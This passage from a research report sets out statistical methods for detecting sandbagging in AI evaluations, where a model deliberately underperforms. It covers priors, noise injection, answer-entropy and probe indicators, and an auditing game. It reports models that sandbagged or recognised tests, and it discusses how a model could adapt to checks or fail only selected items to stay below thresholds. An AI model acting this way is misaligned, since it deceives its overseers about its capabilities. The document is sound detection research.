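An evaluator who is unsure of π can give it a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which works as if they had already seen *a* sandbagging models and *b* honest ones. If they then confirm *s* sandbagging models and *h* honest ones, the posterior mean is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *s* + *h*).

Suppose π is the share of models that sandbag. An evaluator has five models known to be honest and a sixth, of unknown class, that scores 10 out of 20.

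| Prior | Prior mean | Prior 95% interval | Mean after five honest models | Class probability of the sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.003 to 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Without the five honest models, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5, 5) would give the same answer, 0.79, because only the mean of π matters for a single score. The mean changes more slowly under Beta(5, 5) as other models are added, taking 40 honest models to fall to 0.10, compared with eight under Beta(1, 1). If the evaluator has scores but no confirmed classes, the prior keeps its influence for longer, because each score is only partial evidence of a model's class.

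Ortega and colleagues used a Beta(5, 5) prior in the memory experiments because they were mostly uncertain about the share of feigners but did not expect it to be very low, such as 5 per cent, or very high, such as 95. The surveys they cite support this expectation. The estimated rate was 30 per cent among people claiming for injury, disability or chronic pain in one, and 40 per cent in a review of 1,363 people in litigation over mild brain injuries. In another study, 54 per cent of applicants for disability benefits failed two tests of effort.

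There are no comparable surveys of AI models to guide the choice of prior. Beta(5, 5) gives a probability of less than one in a thousand to any share below 10 per cent. If sandbagging is rare in ordinary evaluations, this prior will make many unlucky honest runs look suspicious. Beta(1, 9) puts 61 per cent of its probability below 10 per cent, but only 0.2 per cent above one half. That would be a bad assumption if most of the tested models came from a training process that rewarded underperformance. Under Beta(1, 1), the expected share of sandbagging models before any data is one half, even though the prior looks neutral.

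### A hundred runs of one model

Suppose an evaluator tests one model a hundred times and knows that every run was honest. If models either always sandbag on this test or never do, the hundred runs contain only one draw of z, so a Beta(1, 1) prior on the share of sandbagging models becomes Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 0.33 and a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.78. An evaluator who mistakenly counted the runs as a hundred separate models would get a mean of 0.01 and an upper limit of 0.03.

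The nested version, in which a model can sandbag occasionally, lies between these extremes. With the Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution of tendencies used earlier, a hundred runs of one model give about as much information about the average tendency as one run from each of two models. The hundred runs are still useful for estimating how often that model sandbags.

Related models cause the same problem on a smaller scale. None of the 13 open-weight models that Haroen and colleagues screened reliably faked good behaviour. If these were independent draws, the true share of models that do could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But the models come from only six families, and four of the 13 are versions of Nemotron. If models in a family all behave alike, the upper limit rises to 39 per cent.

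### Letting π depend on the circumstances

A single π for all runs is a poor description if models sandbag mainly when they have a reason to. A hierarchical model gives each run a mixing weight that depends on the model and the test:

logit(π) = α + F + M + T + β₁C + β₂R

α sets the typical level, and F, M and T are adjustments for the model's family, the individual model and the type of evaluation. C is 1 if the prompt states consequences for a high score and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the model shows signs of recognising a test. Each set of adjustments follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and the data determine its spread. This partial pooling keeps a family with few results close to the overall average.

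Suppose π is 2 per cent for a typical model with no stated consequences and no sign that it recognises a test, and that stated consequences multiply the odds by 5 (β₁ = 1.61) and recognition multiplies them by 3 (β₂ = 1.10). Then π is 9 per cent with consequences alone and 23 per cent with both. The probability that a run scoring 10 belongs to the sandbagging class is 0.07 with neither, 0.28 with consequences alone and 0.54 with both. For a family nobody has tested before, the evaluator has to rely on the spread of F. If its standard deviation is 1, the 2 per cent widens to a range of 0.3 to 13 per cent.

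Some evidence supports including C. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed when keeping them would help it achieve a long-term goal. Goals stated in the system prompt also strongly influenced whether it was deceptive, so an evaluator might add a term for them.

The sign of β₂ is much less certain. A model that recognises a test has a reason to underperform only if it also believes that a high score will be held against it. In the experiment by Haroen and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 sandbagged on about 95 per cent of the attempts in which it accepted the note about dangerous capabilities, but on only about 6 per cent of those in which it suspected a trick. Suspecting a trick is also a way of recognising a test, so the prior for β₂ should allow negative values, or the evaluator should use separate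 terms for recognising a test and believing in its consequences. R also comes from the run itself, often from the written reasoning, and an evaluator who uses the same passage as evidence of sandbagging would count it twice.

### What measurements exist

The most detailed figures are for Kimi. Haroen and colleagues first used the note alone, then trained Kimi on invented documents that described the dangerous-capability evaluation as real.

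| Condition | Attempts | Reasoning accepted the note | Sandbagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note, before training | 132 | – | 0% |
| No note, after training | 132 | – | 0% |
| Note, before training | 110 | 42% | 43% |
| Note, after training | 116 | 96% | 96% |

Kimi's rate ranged from 0 to 96 per cent depending on what the note said and whether Kimi believed it, even though the questions and the instruction to underperform on dangerous-capability tests stayed the same. This is good evidence that C belongs in the hierarchical model, but weak evidence about the value of α for models without such an instruction.

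Commercial models differ too. *Scheming research* summarises Apollo Research's assessments of models before release. In September 2025, Apollo found evidence that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 underperformed strategically and was strongly aware of being evaluated. In March 2026, it reported low rates of sandbagging for GPT-5.4 Thinking, similar to those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2. These findings are given in words rather than numbers, so they support including separate terms for model families and individual models but don't provide values for those terms.

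OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 describes sandbagging tests by the same outside evaluators. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of the tasks that the evaluators call deferred subversion. It answered every question correctly on two question-and-answer tests, and it scored 99.6 per cent on another test that gave it an incentive to score below 50. But in 52 per cent of the attempts with that incentive, it mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. The results are therefore consistent with either a model that doesn't sandbag or one that behaves well when it suspects it is being tested.

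A related set of tests gave models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.5 Preview, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 never did so, although Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with research they considered inappropriate. Sabotage differs from sandbagging, so these results support a low π only indirectly.

Assessments can also be missing for reasons related to the behaviour being assessed. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and it found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen so far. If evaluators are more likely to withhold a verdict on models that recognise tests easily, the models with completed assessments will not be a random sample.

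GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help silently in 0.25 per cent of internal safety requests. This is the closest thing to a rate of sandbagging from ordinary use, though the requests were not evaluation runs. With π at 0.0025, a run that scored 8 in the 20-item example would have a probability of only 0.10 of being in the sandbagging class.

### Why these rates may not transfer

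Researchers usually build these scenarios to find out whether a model can sandbag at all, so they give it a clear motive and revise the scenario until the model understands it. Haroen and colleagues typically revised each scenario about three times. This design tends to make the measured rate higher than in ordinary evaluations. A model's suspicion can lower the rate, as it did for Kimi before its extra training. The researchers treat their measurements only as lower bounds on the model's hidden tendency. An evaluator therefore can't correct the rate just by reducing it.

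In studies of model organisms, the share of models that sandbag reflects the study's design, because the researchers choose it. Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as sandbagging only if the password that switched off its underperformance raised its score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task. The improvement also had to be replicable and statistically significant on 100 samples. The 10-point minimum excludes milder cases, so a detector's results on these models may overstate how well it detects sandbagging in general.

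Other tests instruct models to underperform and measure how closely they hit a target accuracy. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers gave 18 models eight target accuracies on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For targets below their normal accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 missed by 11 percentage points on average and QwQ-32B by 56. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by 13 points with extended reasoning and by 37 without it.

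Shanghai AI Lab concludes that models that follow instructions better are more susceptible to sandbagging, but its results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 92 per cent on an instruction-following test but missed its targets by 46 points. A model that fails when told to is following instructions, so how accurately it hits its targets doesn't show how often it would fail unprompted. The figures are more useful for setting a prior on q, the success rate under sandbagging, and for deciding whether to include reasoning mode in the hierarchical model.

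An evaluator who still wants to use such a study should give it very little weight. Counting Kimi's 110 attempts with the note as 110 separate models would raise the mean of a Beta(1, 9) prior from 0.10 to 0.40. Counting them as one model that sandbags 43 per cent of the time would raise it to 0.13. Even the smaller update assumes that Kimi, with its planted goal, belongs to the population the evaluator is interested in.

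### The objection that base rates are too unstable

Mossman and Hart proposed in 1996 that clinicians use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that someone is feigning. As Ortega and colleagues recount, Rogers and Salekin objected two years later that the rule assumes a base rate that is measurable and fairly stable. Rogers and Salekin thought the approach had little clinical use because estimates of how common feigning was varied so much.

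In *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice*, Svete, Tindell and colleagues studied 1,300 people from one practice in Kentucky and note that the prevalence of malingering differs widely between legal and medical settings. The objection is even stronger for AI models, since Kimi's sandbagging rate went from 0 to 96 per cent without any change in the questions.

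Ortega and colleagues reply partly that newer surveys agree better than the old ones, but the surveys they cite still range from 30 to 54 per cent, which would move the class probability for a score of 10 from 0.62 to 0.82. Their better reply is that a latent-class model can estimate π from the data being analysed. The rate then only has to describe the runs in that dataset, and a hierarchical model can even let π differ between conditions. However, estimation works well only with enough models and well-separated classes, and an evaluator with one new model has neither a stable base rate nor the data to estimate one.

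An evaluator who leaves π out of the calculation still makes an assumption about it, but doesn't state it. For example, flagging every run with a likelihood ratio above 9 gives the same decisions as setting π at 0.10 and flagging every run whose probability of sandbagging is above one half.

The remaining option is to report the results over a range of priors, as Ortega and colleagues did. For AI models the range should be much wider than their 30 to 50 per cent. If π could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.50, the probability of sandbagging given a score of 10 is between 0.004 and 0.79, which is too wide a range to show whether sandbagging occurred. A score of 6 gives a probability of 0.36 at the lowest prior. Only scores of 5 or less make sandbagging the more probable explanation across the whole range of priors.

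The evaluator should vary the other assumptions at the same time. If success rates vary within each class, following the Beta(7, 3) and Beta(4, 6) distributions from the earlier example, even a score of zero has a likelihood ratio of only about 230. With π at 0.001, a run with that score has a 0.19 probability of belonging to the sandbagging class, so no score on the test could make sandbagging the more probable explanation.

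### A lump of probability at zero

A Beta prior never allows for the possibility that nobody is sandbagging. However many honest models the evaluator sees, the estimate of π gets smaller but stays above zero. If "none of these runs is sandbagging" is a serious hypothesis, the prior can give it a probability w of its own and spread the rest over a Beta distribution. The probability of the scores is then

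w × P(scores | π = 0) + (1 − w) × P(scores | π from the Beta distribution)

The evaluator can fit this the same way as the two-class mixture, and can also report the probability that there is no second class. This helps because an empty class can produce a large but meaningless gap between p and q.

If w is 0.5 and the rest of the prior is Beta(1, 9), the average π is 0.05. A single run with a score of 8 then has a 0.71 probability of being sandbagged, compared with 0.84 without the lump at zero. The same score lowers the probability that π is zero from 0.50 to 0.15. One confirmed case of sandbagging would lower that probability to zero.

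The result depends heavily on the Beta distribution used alongside the lump at zero. After five models known to be honest, the probability that π is zero rises from 0.50 to 0.61 with Beta(1, 9), to 0.86 with Beta(1, 1) and to 0.94 with Beta(5, 5). If π follows Beta(5, 5), sandbagging is common and five honest models in a row are unlikely, so observing them strongly favours zero. An evaluator who chooses such a prior out of caution can therefore become confident, after very little evidence, that there is no sandbagging.

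A lump of prior probability at π = 0 is hard to defend for all models in all evaluations, since experiments have shown that models can sandbag. It is more reasonable for a particular condition, such as ordinary questions with no stated consequences, where Kimi sandbagged on none of its 132 attempts before training. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 2.2 per cent. The lump also makes the mixture model more sensitive to errors in the honest distribution. If the honest success rate is fixed at 0.70, one crashed run that scores 2 out of 20 would make π = 0 look almost impossible.

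## Adding evidence other than the score

An evaluator who knows only that a run scored 10 out of 20 has to rely heavily on the prior, but most runs contain more evidence than the score. The model's written reasoning may mention a reason to fail, its answers may cluster on one letter, or it may show an unusual pattern of right and wrong answers, which person-fit statistics measure. This evidence can also separate runs with similar scores. In the earlier example, sandbagging runs and runs that hit their output limit both averaged about 8 correct answers, but only the sandbagging runs should show signs of deliberate failure.

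To use such a sign, the evaluator gives it a probability in each class. Suppose an automatic check puts a flag on a share a of sandbagging runs and a share b of honest ones. The probability of a score of k together with a flag is then

P(k, flag) = (1 − π) × Bin(k | n, p) × b + π × Bin(k | n, q) × a

For a run without a flag, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b. In terms of odds, the flag's likelihood ratio is a / b if it appears and (1 − a) / (1 − b) if it doesn't. The evaluator multiplies this by the score's likelihood ratio.

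Suppose, with invented rates, that the flag appears on 60 per cent of sandbagging runs and 10 per cent of honest ones, so its likelihood ratio is 6. A score of 10 has a ratio of 3.8, and multiplying the two gives 22.8. With π at 0.10, the class probability rises from 0.30 with the score alone to 0.72 with the flag added. If the run has no flag, the same score gives 0.16. The flag lowers the break-even π from 0.21 to 0.04, so readers with quite different priors could agree that the run was probably sandbagged.

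### How many indicators the model needs

This example treats a and b as known. If an evaluator has to estimate them from unlabelled runs, two yes-or-no indicators are not enough. They can produce four patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the evaluator has only three free numbers to estimate five unknowns: π and two rates for each indicator.

Suppose two flags each appear on 15 per cent of runs, and appear together on 4.5 per cent. This could happen if one run in ten is sandbagged and each flag appears on 60 per cent of sandbagged runs and 10 per cent of honest ones, as above. It could also happen if half of all runs are sandbagged and each flag appears on 30 per cent of those runs and never on honest ones. A run with neither flag has a 2 per cent probability of being sandbagged in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

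| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two indicators, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two indicators, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three indicators, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four indicators, one population | 9 | 15 |

A third indicator gives the model as many equations as unknowns, just as a third item did for scores. The score can be one of the three indicators if the evaluator divides it into low and high, which also avoids assuming that scores within a class follow a binomial distribution.

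Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that a second population can replace the third indicator. They considered two medical tests applied to two groups with different rates of disease. The second group adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its rate of disease. In general, R tests need at least R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) groups.

For AI evaluations, the two groups could be runs of one model with and without a stated reason to underperform. Suppose that when the reason is stated, each flag appears on 30 per cent of runs and both appear on 15 per cent. The first explanation fits if π is 0.40 for these runs. The second would require every run to be sandbagged, but then both flags would appear on only 9 per cent of runs, so the evaluator can rule it out.

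Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases respectively. In a separate study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent. The estimates match these figures well, but the groups were so different that treating the older test as perfect gave almost the same results for the newer one.

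Evaluators will rarely have such a contrast. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, warn that the method can perform very poorly when the disease is about equally common in both groups. Even a large difference in prevalence may not be enough if there is little data. For a planned trial in cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would determine a detection rate of 70 per cent to within about five percentage points.

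Label switching affects these equations too. Hui and Walter decide which class is which by assuming that the established test is better than chance, which here means that a flag appears more often on sandbagging runs than on honest ones.

The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the tests are conditionally independent. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists both assumptions alongside the difference in prevalence. The first could easily fail in an AI evaluation. If a prompt describes consequences, even an honest model may discuss them, so a flag based on its reasoning may appear more often. If error rates differ between conditions, two indicators leave ten unknowns and still only six frequencies. With three indicators, prevalence and error rates can be estimated separately in each condition.

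### Signals that make the same mistakes

Conditional independence means that, once the class of a run is known, one signal provides no further information about another. The evaluator assumed this when multiplying 3.8 by 6. If the two signals tend to be wrong on the same runs, the product counts some of the evidence twice.

A confusing prompt might make some honest runs score badly and also set off the flag. The flag might then appear on 30 per cent of the honest runs that score 10, but on only 10 per cent of honest runs overall. If its rate on sandbagging runs is still 60 per cent, the flag's likelihood ratio at that score is 2, and the probability of sandbagging is 0.46 instead of 0.72. If a reviewer flagged runs only because they scored low, the flag would add no information, and the probability would stay at 0.30.

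Correlation also distorts the estimated error rates. Suppose three flags each appear on 60 per cent of sandbagging runs and 10 per cent of honest ones. The first two share a weakness, so they appear together on 5 per cent of honest runs instead of the 1 per cent that independence implies. The table shows what a model that assumes independence would estimate from unlimited data.

| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
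|---|---|---|
| Share of sandbagging runs | 10% | 22% |
| First two flags, on sandbagging runs | 60% | 60% |
| First two flags, on honest runs | 10% | 2% |
| Third flag, on sandbagging runs | 60% | 32% |
| Third flag, on honest runs | 10% | 10% |

The two correlated flags look more accurate than they are, and the independent one looks less accurate. The estimated share of sandbagging runs more than doubles because the model wrongly classifies many of the honest runs with both correlated flags as sandbagging. These estimates reproduce the frequencies of all eight patterns, so a check of the model's fit would not reveal the error. The two trials of the TOMM probably dominated the analysis by Mossman and colleagues in a similar way.

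An evaluator can add a term for the correlation between the flags. In the method that Lewis and Torgerson describe, the probability that both flags appear on a sandbagging run becomes a₁ × a₂ plus a covariance, which is zero if the flags are independent. Each covariance is another unknown to estimate. Three indicators provide only enough frequencies to estimate the existing unknowns, but four provide six extra.

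Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used a more general method that gave each simulated patient a hidden value. This value raised or lowered the detection rates of several similar tests together, as a severe infection might. Models that left out this correlation gave biased error rates, and their 95 per cent intervals missed the true values too often. Allowing for correlation made the estimates only slightly less precise, even when there was none, so Keddie and colleagues recommend it as the default. For evaluation runs, the hidden value could represent how strongly an AI model is holding back, which would affect its score and its flags together.

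According to *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis*, ignoring correlation between tests can also make a statistical model add classes that don't exist. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to be correlated, based on how they work. An evaluator could start by assuming that two flags based on the same written reasoning are correlated.

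### Improvement under noise

Adding random noise to a model's weights should make an honest model worse, but it may improve a sandbagging model by disrupting whatever makes it fail. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* turns this idea into an indicator. Tice and colleagues tested about 100 noise strengths, each with five sets of random values, and divided the best accuracy they found by the accuracy without noise.

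For models answering normally, the average improvement ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 across models and benchmarks. For models told to underperform, or trained to do so unless given a password, it ranged from 1.18 to 10.3. Mistral Large was told in a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well on a mathematics test, but it was not instructed to fail. Its ratio was 1.5, and its accuracy on 30 problems rose from 67 to 100 per cent in two of the noise trials.

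Tice and colleagues' classifier averaged 96.2 per cent accuracy on models not in its training data. Accuracy combines missed sandbaggers with false alarms, so it does not give the separate values of a and b that a mixture model needs.

The method worked much less well when Taylor and colleagues tried a variant of it on the two sandbagging models from their auditing exercise. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed normally, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.08. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60 per cent of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36 per cent of the others. A flag would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.7, and would raise the class probability for a score of 10 from 0.30 to only 0.41.

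The improvement ratio can also be correlated with the score. If an honest model with a capability of 70 per cent has an unlucky run and gets 10 out of 20, a later run with harmless noise will probably score about 14, giving a ratio of 1.4 from luck alone. An evaluator should therefore measure the accuracy without noise on runs other than the one being classified. Picking the best of about 500 noisy results also favours lucky ones, especially on a short test.

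### Below-chance scores and favourite letters

The below-chance rule from memory testing can also be applied to multiple-choice evaluations. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Jon-Paul Cacioli told three small language models to underperform deliberately on ten-option questions, where random guessing would score about 10 per cent. He tested each model on 500 questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6 per cent.

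The rule raised no false alarms in the 24 combinations without an instruction to underperform, but it also missed all 12 combinations with one, so it can't help an evaluator. Those 12 misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before to between 61 and 89 per cent of the questions. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied, so only its four combinations really tested whether the rule detects sandbagging.

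Qwen and Phi were able to avoid correct answers. When Cacioli told them to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to as little as 2.4 per cent and Phi's to 3.0. They evidently didn't treat "deliberately underperform" as the same instruction. Cacioli notes that larger models may respond differently.

Llama underperformed by favouring certain letters, so Cacioli measured how evenly the answers were spread over the ten positions. Normalised entropy is

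H = −(f₁ ln f₁ + … + f₁₀ ln f₁₀) / ln 10

where f₁ to f₁₀ are the shares of answers at each position. It is 1 if the model uses every letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one.

In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, telling Llama to underperform lowered its entropy from 0.972 to 0.681 and its accuracy from 38.0 to 21.7 per cent. About half its answers were E, and this share barely changed when Cacioli rotated the options so that each letter had different content. Llama then answered 72 per cent of questions correctly when the correct answer was E and 4 per cent when it was A. Entropy hardly changed for Qwen and Phi, which again mostly did not follow the instruction.

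A third study, *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (Cacioli, 2026), gives some idea of the errors to expect. Cacioli gave two Llama models six different instructions to do badly. An entropy cut-off of 0.90 would have caught 10 of the 12 combinations of model and instruction, missing only the vaguest instruction for both models, although it lowered their accuracy by about eight percentage points. Cacioli describes the false-positive rate as unknown.

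The same study found that low entropy can occur without sandbagging. When the prompt contained no question, or asked only for a random letter, both models always gave the same letter. Entropy stayed at or above 0.90 when the prompt had real options with either a nonsense question or an instruction to pick any option. A formatting fault that removes the question from the prompt could therefore produce both a low score and a flag.

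Low-entropy answers can still be informative. Under the standard sandbagging instruction, both Llama models still did better on the questions they had found easier when answering honestly. The evaluator could use this link between accuracy and difficulty as another indicator, since it and the entropy check gave the same result in only half of Cacioli's conditions. But entropy and the score are likely to be correlated among sandbagging runs, because a run with more answers on one preferred letter will usually have fewer correct answers.

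### The auditing game

In most tests of the indicators described so far, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, was a stricter test. The detection team didn't know how many of the five models were sandbagging or how the other team had trained them. Two were sandbagging and three were benign.

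In the first phase, the detection team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activations. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table gives the team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
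| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Its stated probabilities were probably exaggerated, because the rules required a probability of at least 90 per cent for a sandbagging model and at most 50 per cent for a benign one. Taken literally, the phase-one verdicts imply that a flagged model is more likely to be honest, since the team flagged all three benign models but only one of the two sandbagging ones. Five models are far too few to estimate how flag rates differ between the two groups, but the result shows that signals that seem reasonable can be badly misleading.

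Yew's case also shows how much the expected capability matters. Yew had only the abilities of the small reference model, but the team expected more and read its ordinary failures as suspicious.

Activation probes did better than the transcripts. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a pattern in a model's internal activity, here one associated with dishonest statements. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but the team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The probes for Oak failed a validation check, and some probes reacted to benign models. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but normal when the team later used a larger, more varied set. A probe's false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on the comparison data.

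Fine-tuning was the most effective method. The team trained as many models as time allowed, each on a single correct demonstration from an evaluation, and measured how much accuracy improved. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time to try it on the cybersecurity task where Oak was sandbagging, but a later test raised Oak's accuracy there by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised accuracy by only 13 points, so most of the gain from fine-tuning came from something other than removing the sandbagging.

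Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. The researchers think more time would probably have corrected the verdicts on Oak and Yew, but they reached that view after learning the answers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging rather than detect it. They also caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

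### Error rates that can change

A mixture model normally treats a and b as constants, but Lewis and Torgerson point out that even a medical test's accuracy depends on the population tested. In the auditing game's trial round, which used simpler models, the team flagged none of the three benign models, but in phase one of the final round it flagged all three benign models. An evaluator who used the trial round's false-alarm rate would have been far too confident in the final verdicts.

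Rates can also change without anyone trying to defeat a detector. Some developers train models to ignore the order of answer options, which Cacioli notes could remove the position signal. He also suggests the signal may work worst on the most sophisticated models, which could underperform without favouring one letter.

A model with information about an indicator, or a developer who wants to hide a capability, may deliberately evade the indicator. The rules of the auditing game prohibited training models against detectors that read their internal activity, so the probes did relatively well on models that nobody had optimised to defeat them.

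The possibility that a model has adapted weakens the evidence from a missing flag more than the evidence from a flag that appears. Suppose a sandbagging model has a 50 per cent chance of having adapted. Each flag then appears on 10 per cent of its runs if it has adapted, the same rate as on honest runs, and on 60 per cent if it has not. Assume also that the flags are independent given the run's class and whether the model has adapted, and that π is 0.10. The table shows the class probability for a run that scores 10.

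| Result of the checks | Fixed rates | Possible adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| One check, flag present | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One check, no flag | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Three checks, all flags present | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Three checks, no flags | 0.04 | 0.19 |

If the flag rates are fixed, three checks without a flag make sandbagging very unlikely. If the model may have adapted to the checks, the same result lowers the probability of sandbagging only from 0.30 to 0.19. More checks of this kind could not bring it below 0.17, because an adapted sandbagger passes them as easily as an honest model does.

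The last column still depends on a stable false-alarm rate. If that rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent, as it might for an unfamiliar type of model, a flag has a likelihood ratio of at most 2. An evaluator should therefore give a and b wide priors, let them differ between model families, and let the detection rates of related indicators fall together. Model organisms can provide a rough starting point for those priors.

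## Partial sandbagging

The two-class model treats a sandbagging run as sandbagged from beginning to end. But an AI model that only has to stay below a safety threshold can fail a few of the questions that matter and answer the rest honestly, and its score will then look unremarkable.

### Forms of partial sandbagging

Partial sandbagging takes at least four forms. A model may sandbag in some runs and try honestly in others, as Kimi K2.6 did. It may fail only some items, such as those on a dangerous subject. It may sandbag only when it sees a trigger, such as a phrase in the prompt. Or it may lower its overall score to a target, which language models can do with some accuracy.

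| Form | Example | Can one indicator per run represent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some runs | Sandbags in four runs out of ten | Yes |
| Some items or domains | Fails the virology questions and passes the others | No |
| Trigger | Fails whenever the prompt mentions deployment | Yes, if the trigger applies to the whole run |
| Target score | Scores 50 per cent where it could score 80 | Yes, if all sandbagging runs share one target |

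Real cases can combine these forms. Taylor and colleagues built two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, that both underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on a broader range of tasks than Oak, so a single indicator for each run suits it better.

Aiming for a target score can also make a model's scores vary less than a binomial predicts. On a 20-item test with a success rate of 50 per cent, the binomial standard deviation is about 2.2 items. A model that answers all the items in one conversation can keep count and score exactly 10 every time. The beta-binomial model can't represent this, because it can only add variation to the binomial. If the evaluator asks each item in a separate conversation, the model can't keep count and has to decide item by item.

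### How the two-class model fails

Suppose that p is 0.80 and q is 0.10, and that a model sandbags on a fifth of the items in each run. On a 20-item test, it gets an average of 12.8 of the 16 honest items right and 0.4 of the other four, so its expected score is 13.2. For a score of 13, the likelihood ratio is

LR = (0.10 / 0.80)¹³ × (0.90 / 0.20)⁷ ≈ 0.00000007

or about 7 in 100 million. With π at 0.10, the two-class model therefore classifies the run as honest with near certainty. An honest run scores exactly 13 only about 5 per cent of the time, but a run that fails nine items in ten almost never does, and the model considers no other explanation.

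The error also affects the capability estimate. Suppose that of 100 runs, 45 are honest, 45 are sandbagged on a fifth of their items, and ten are sandbagged throughout. The ten very low scores keep q near 0.10, so a two-class fit groups the other 90 runs into one class and estimates p at about 0.73. The evaluator would conclude that only ten of the runs were sandbagged, when 55 were sandbagged at least in part, and would understate the capability by seven percentage points.

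### More classes

The simplest repair is to add classes, each with its own share of the runs and its own success rate:

P(k) = π₁ × Bin(k | n, r₁) + π₂ × Bin(k | n, r₂) + … + π_K × Bin(k | n, r_K)

A class with a rate of 0.66 would fit the partly sandbagged runs. A score of 13 is 3.4 times as probable in that class as in the honest one. If 80 per cent of runs are honest and each sandbagging class has 10 per cent, a run with that score has a 0.30 probability of being partly sandbagged. But the mean scores of the honest and partial classes are only about 1.4 standard deviations apart on 20 items, so it would often be unclear from the scores alone which class a run belongs to. Sandbagging on a tenth or a third of the items would need yet another class.

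Psychologists have used intermediate classes for job applicants who exaggerate their good qualities on personality questionnaires. Brown and Böckenholt (2022), in *Intermittent Faking of Personality Profiles in High-Stakes Assessments*, describe an earlier analysis by Zickar and colleagues that sorted people into honest responders, slight fakers and extreme fakers. Brown and Böckenholt believe the slight fakers are an artefact. They think few applicants would deliberately present themselves as half-good, and that the class appears because the model can't represent someone who fakes some answers and gives others honestly.

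This argument is weaker for AI evaluations. An applicant usually gains by looking as good as possible, whereas a model that loses a capability if it scores above 50 per cent has a reason to aim just below that figure. An intermediate class could then describe what the model is doing. The class could also result from averaging over items the model answered honestly and items on which it held back, as Brown and Böckenholt suspect happens with people. The total score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

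### An indicator for each item

The evaluator can instead give every item its own indicator. Let x_ij be 1 if run i gets item j right, and let λ be the probability that the model withholds an item. Then

P(x_ij = 1) = (1 − λ) × p + λ × q

With p at 0.80, q at 0.10 and λ at 0.20, the success rate is 0.66. An honest model with a capability of 0.66 produces the same distribution of scores. Each draw of the indicator now affects only one item, so the problem is the same as with one-item runs. Using item-level indicators therefore requires evidence about which items the model withheld.

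Educational researchers found such evidence in response times. Students who don't care about a test often answer faster than anyone could read the question. Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, introduced an "effort-moderated" model that treats these answers separately. The version that uses the simplest form of item response theory is

P(x_ij = 1) = s_ij × σ(θᵢ − bⱼ) + (1 − s_ij) × g

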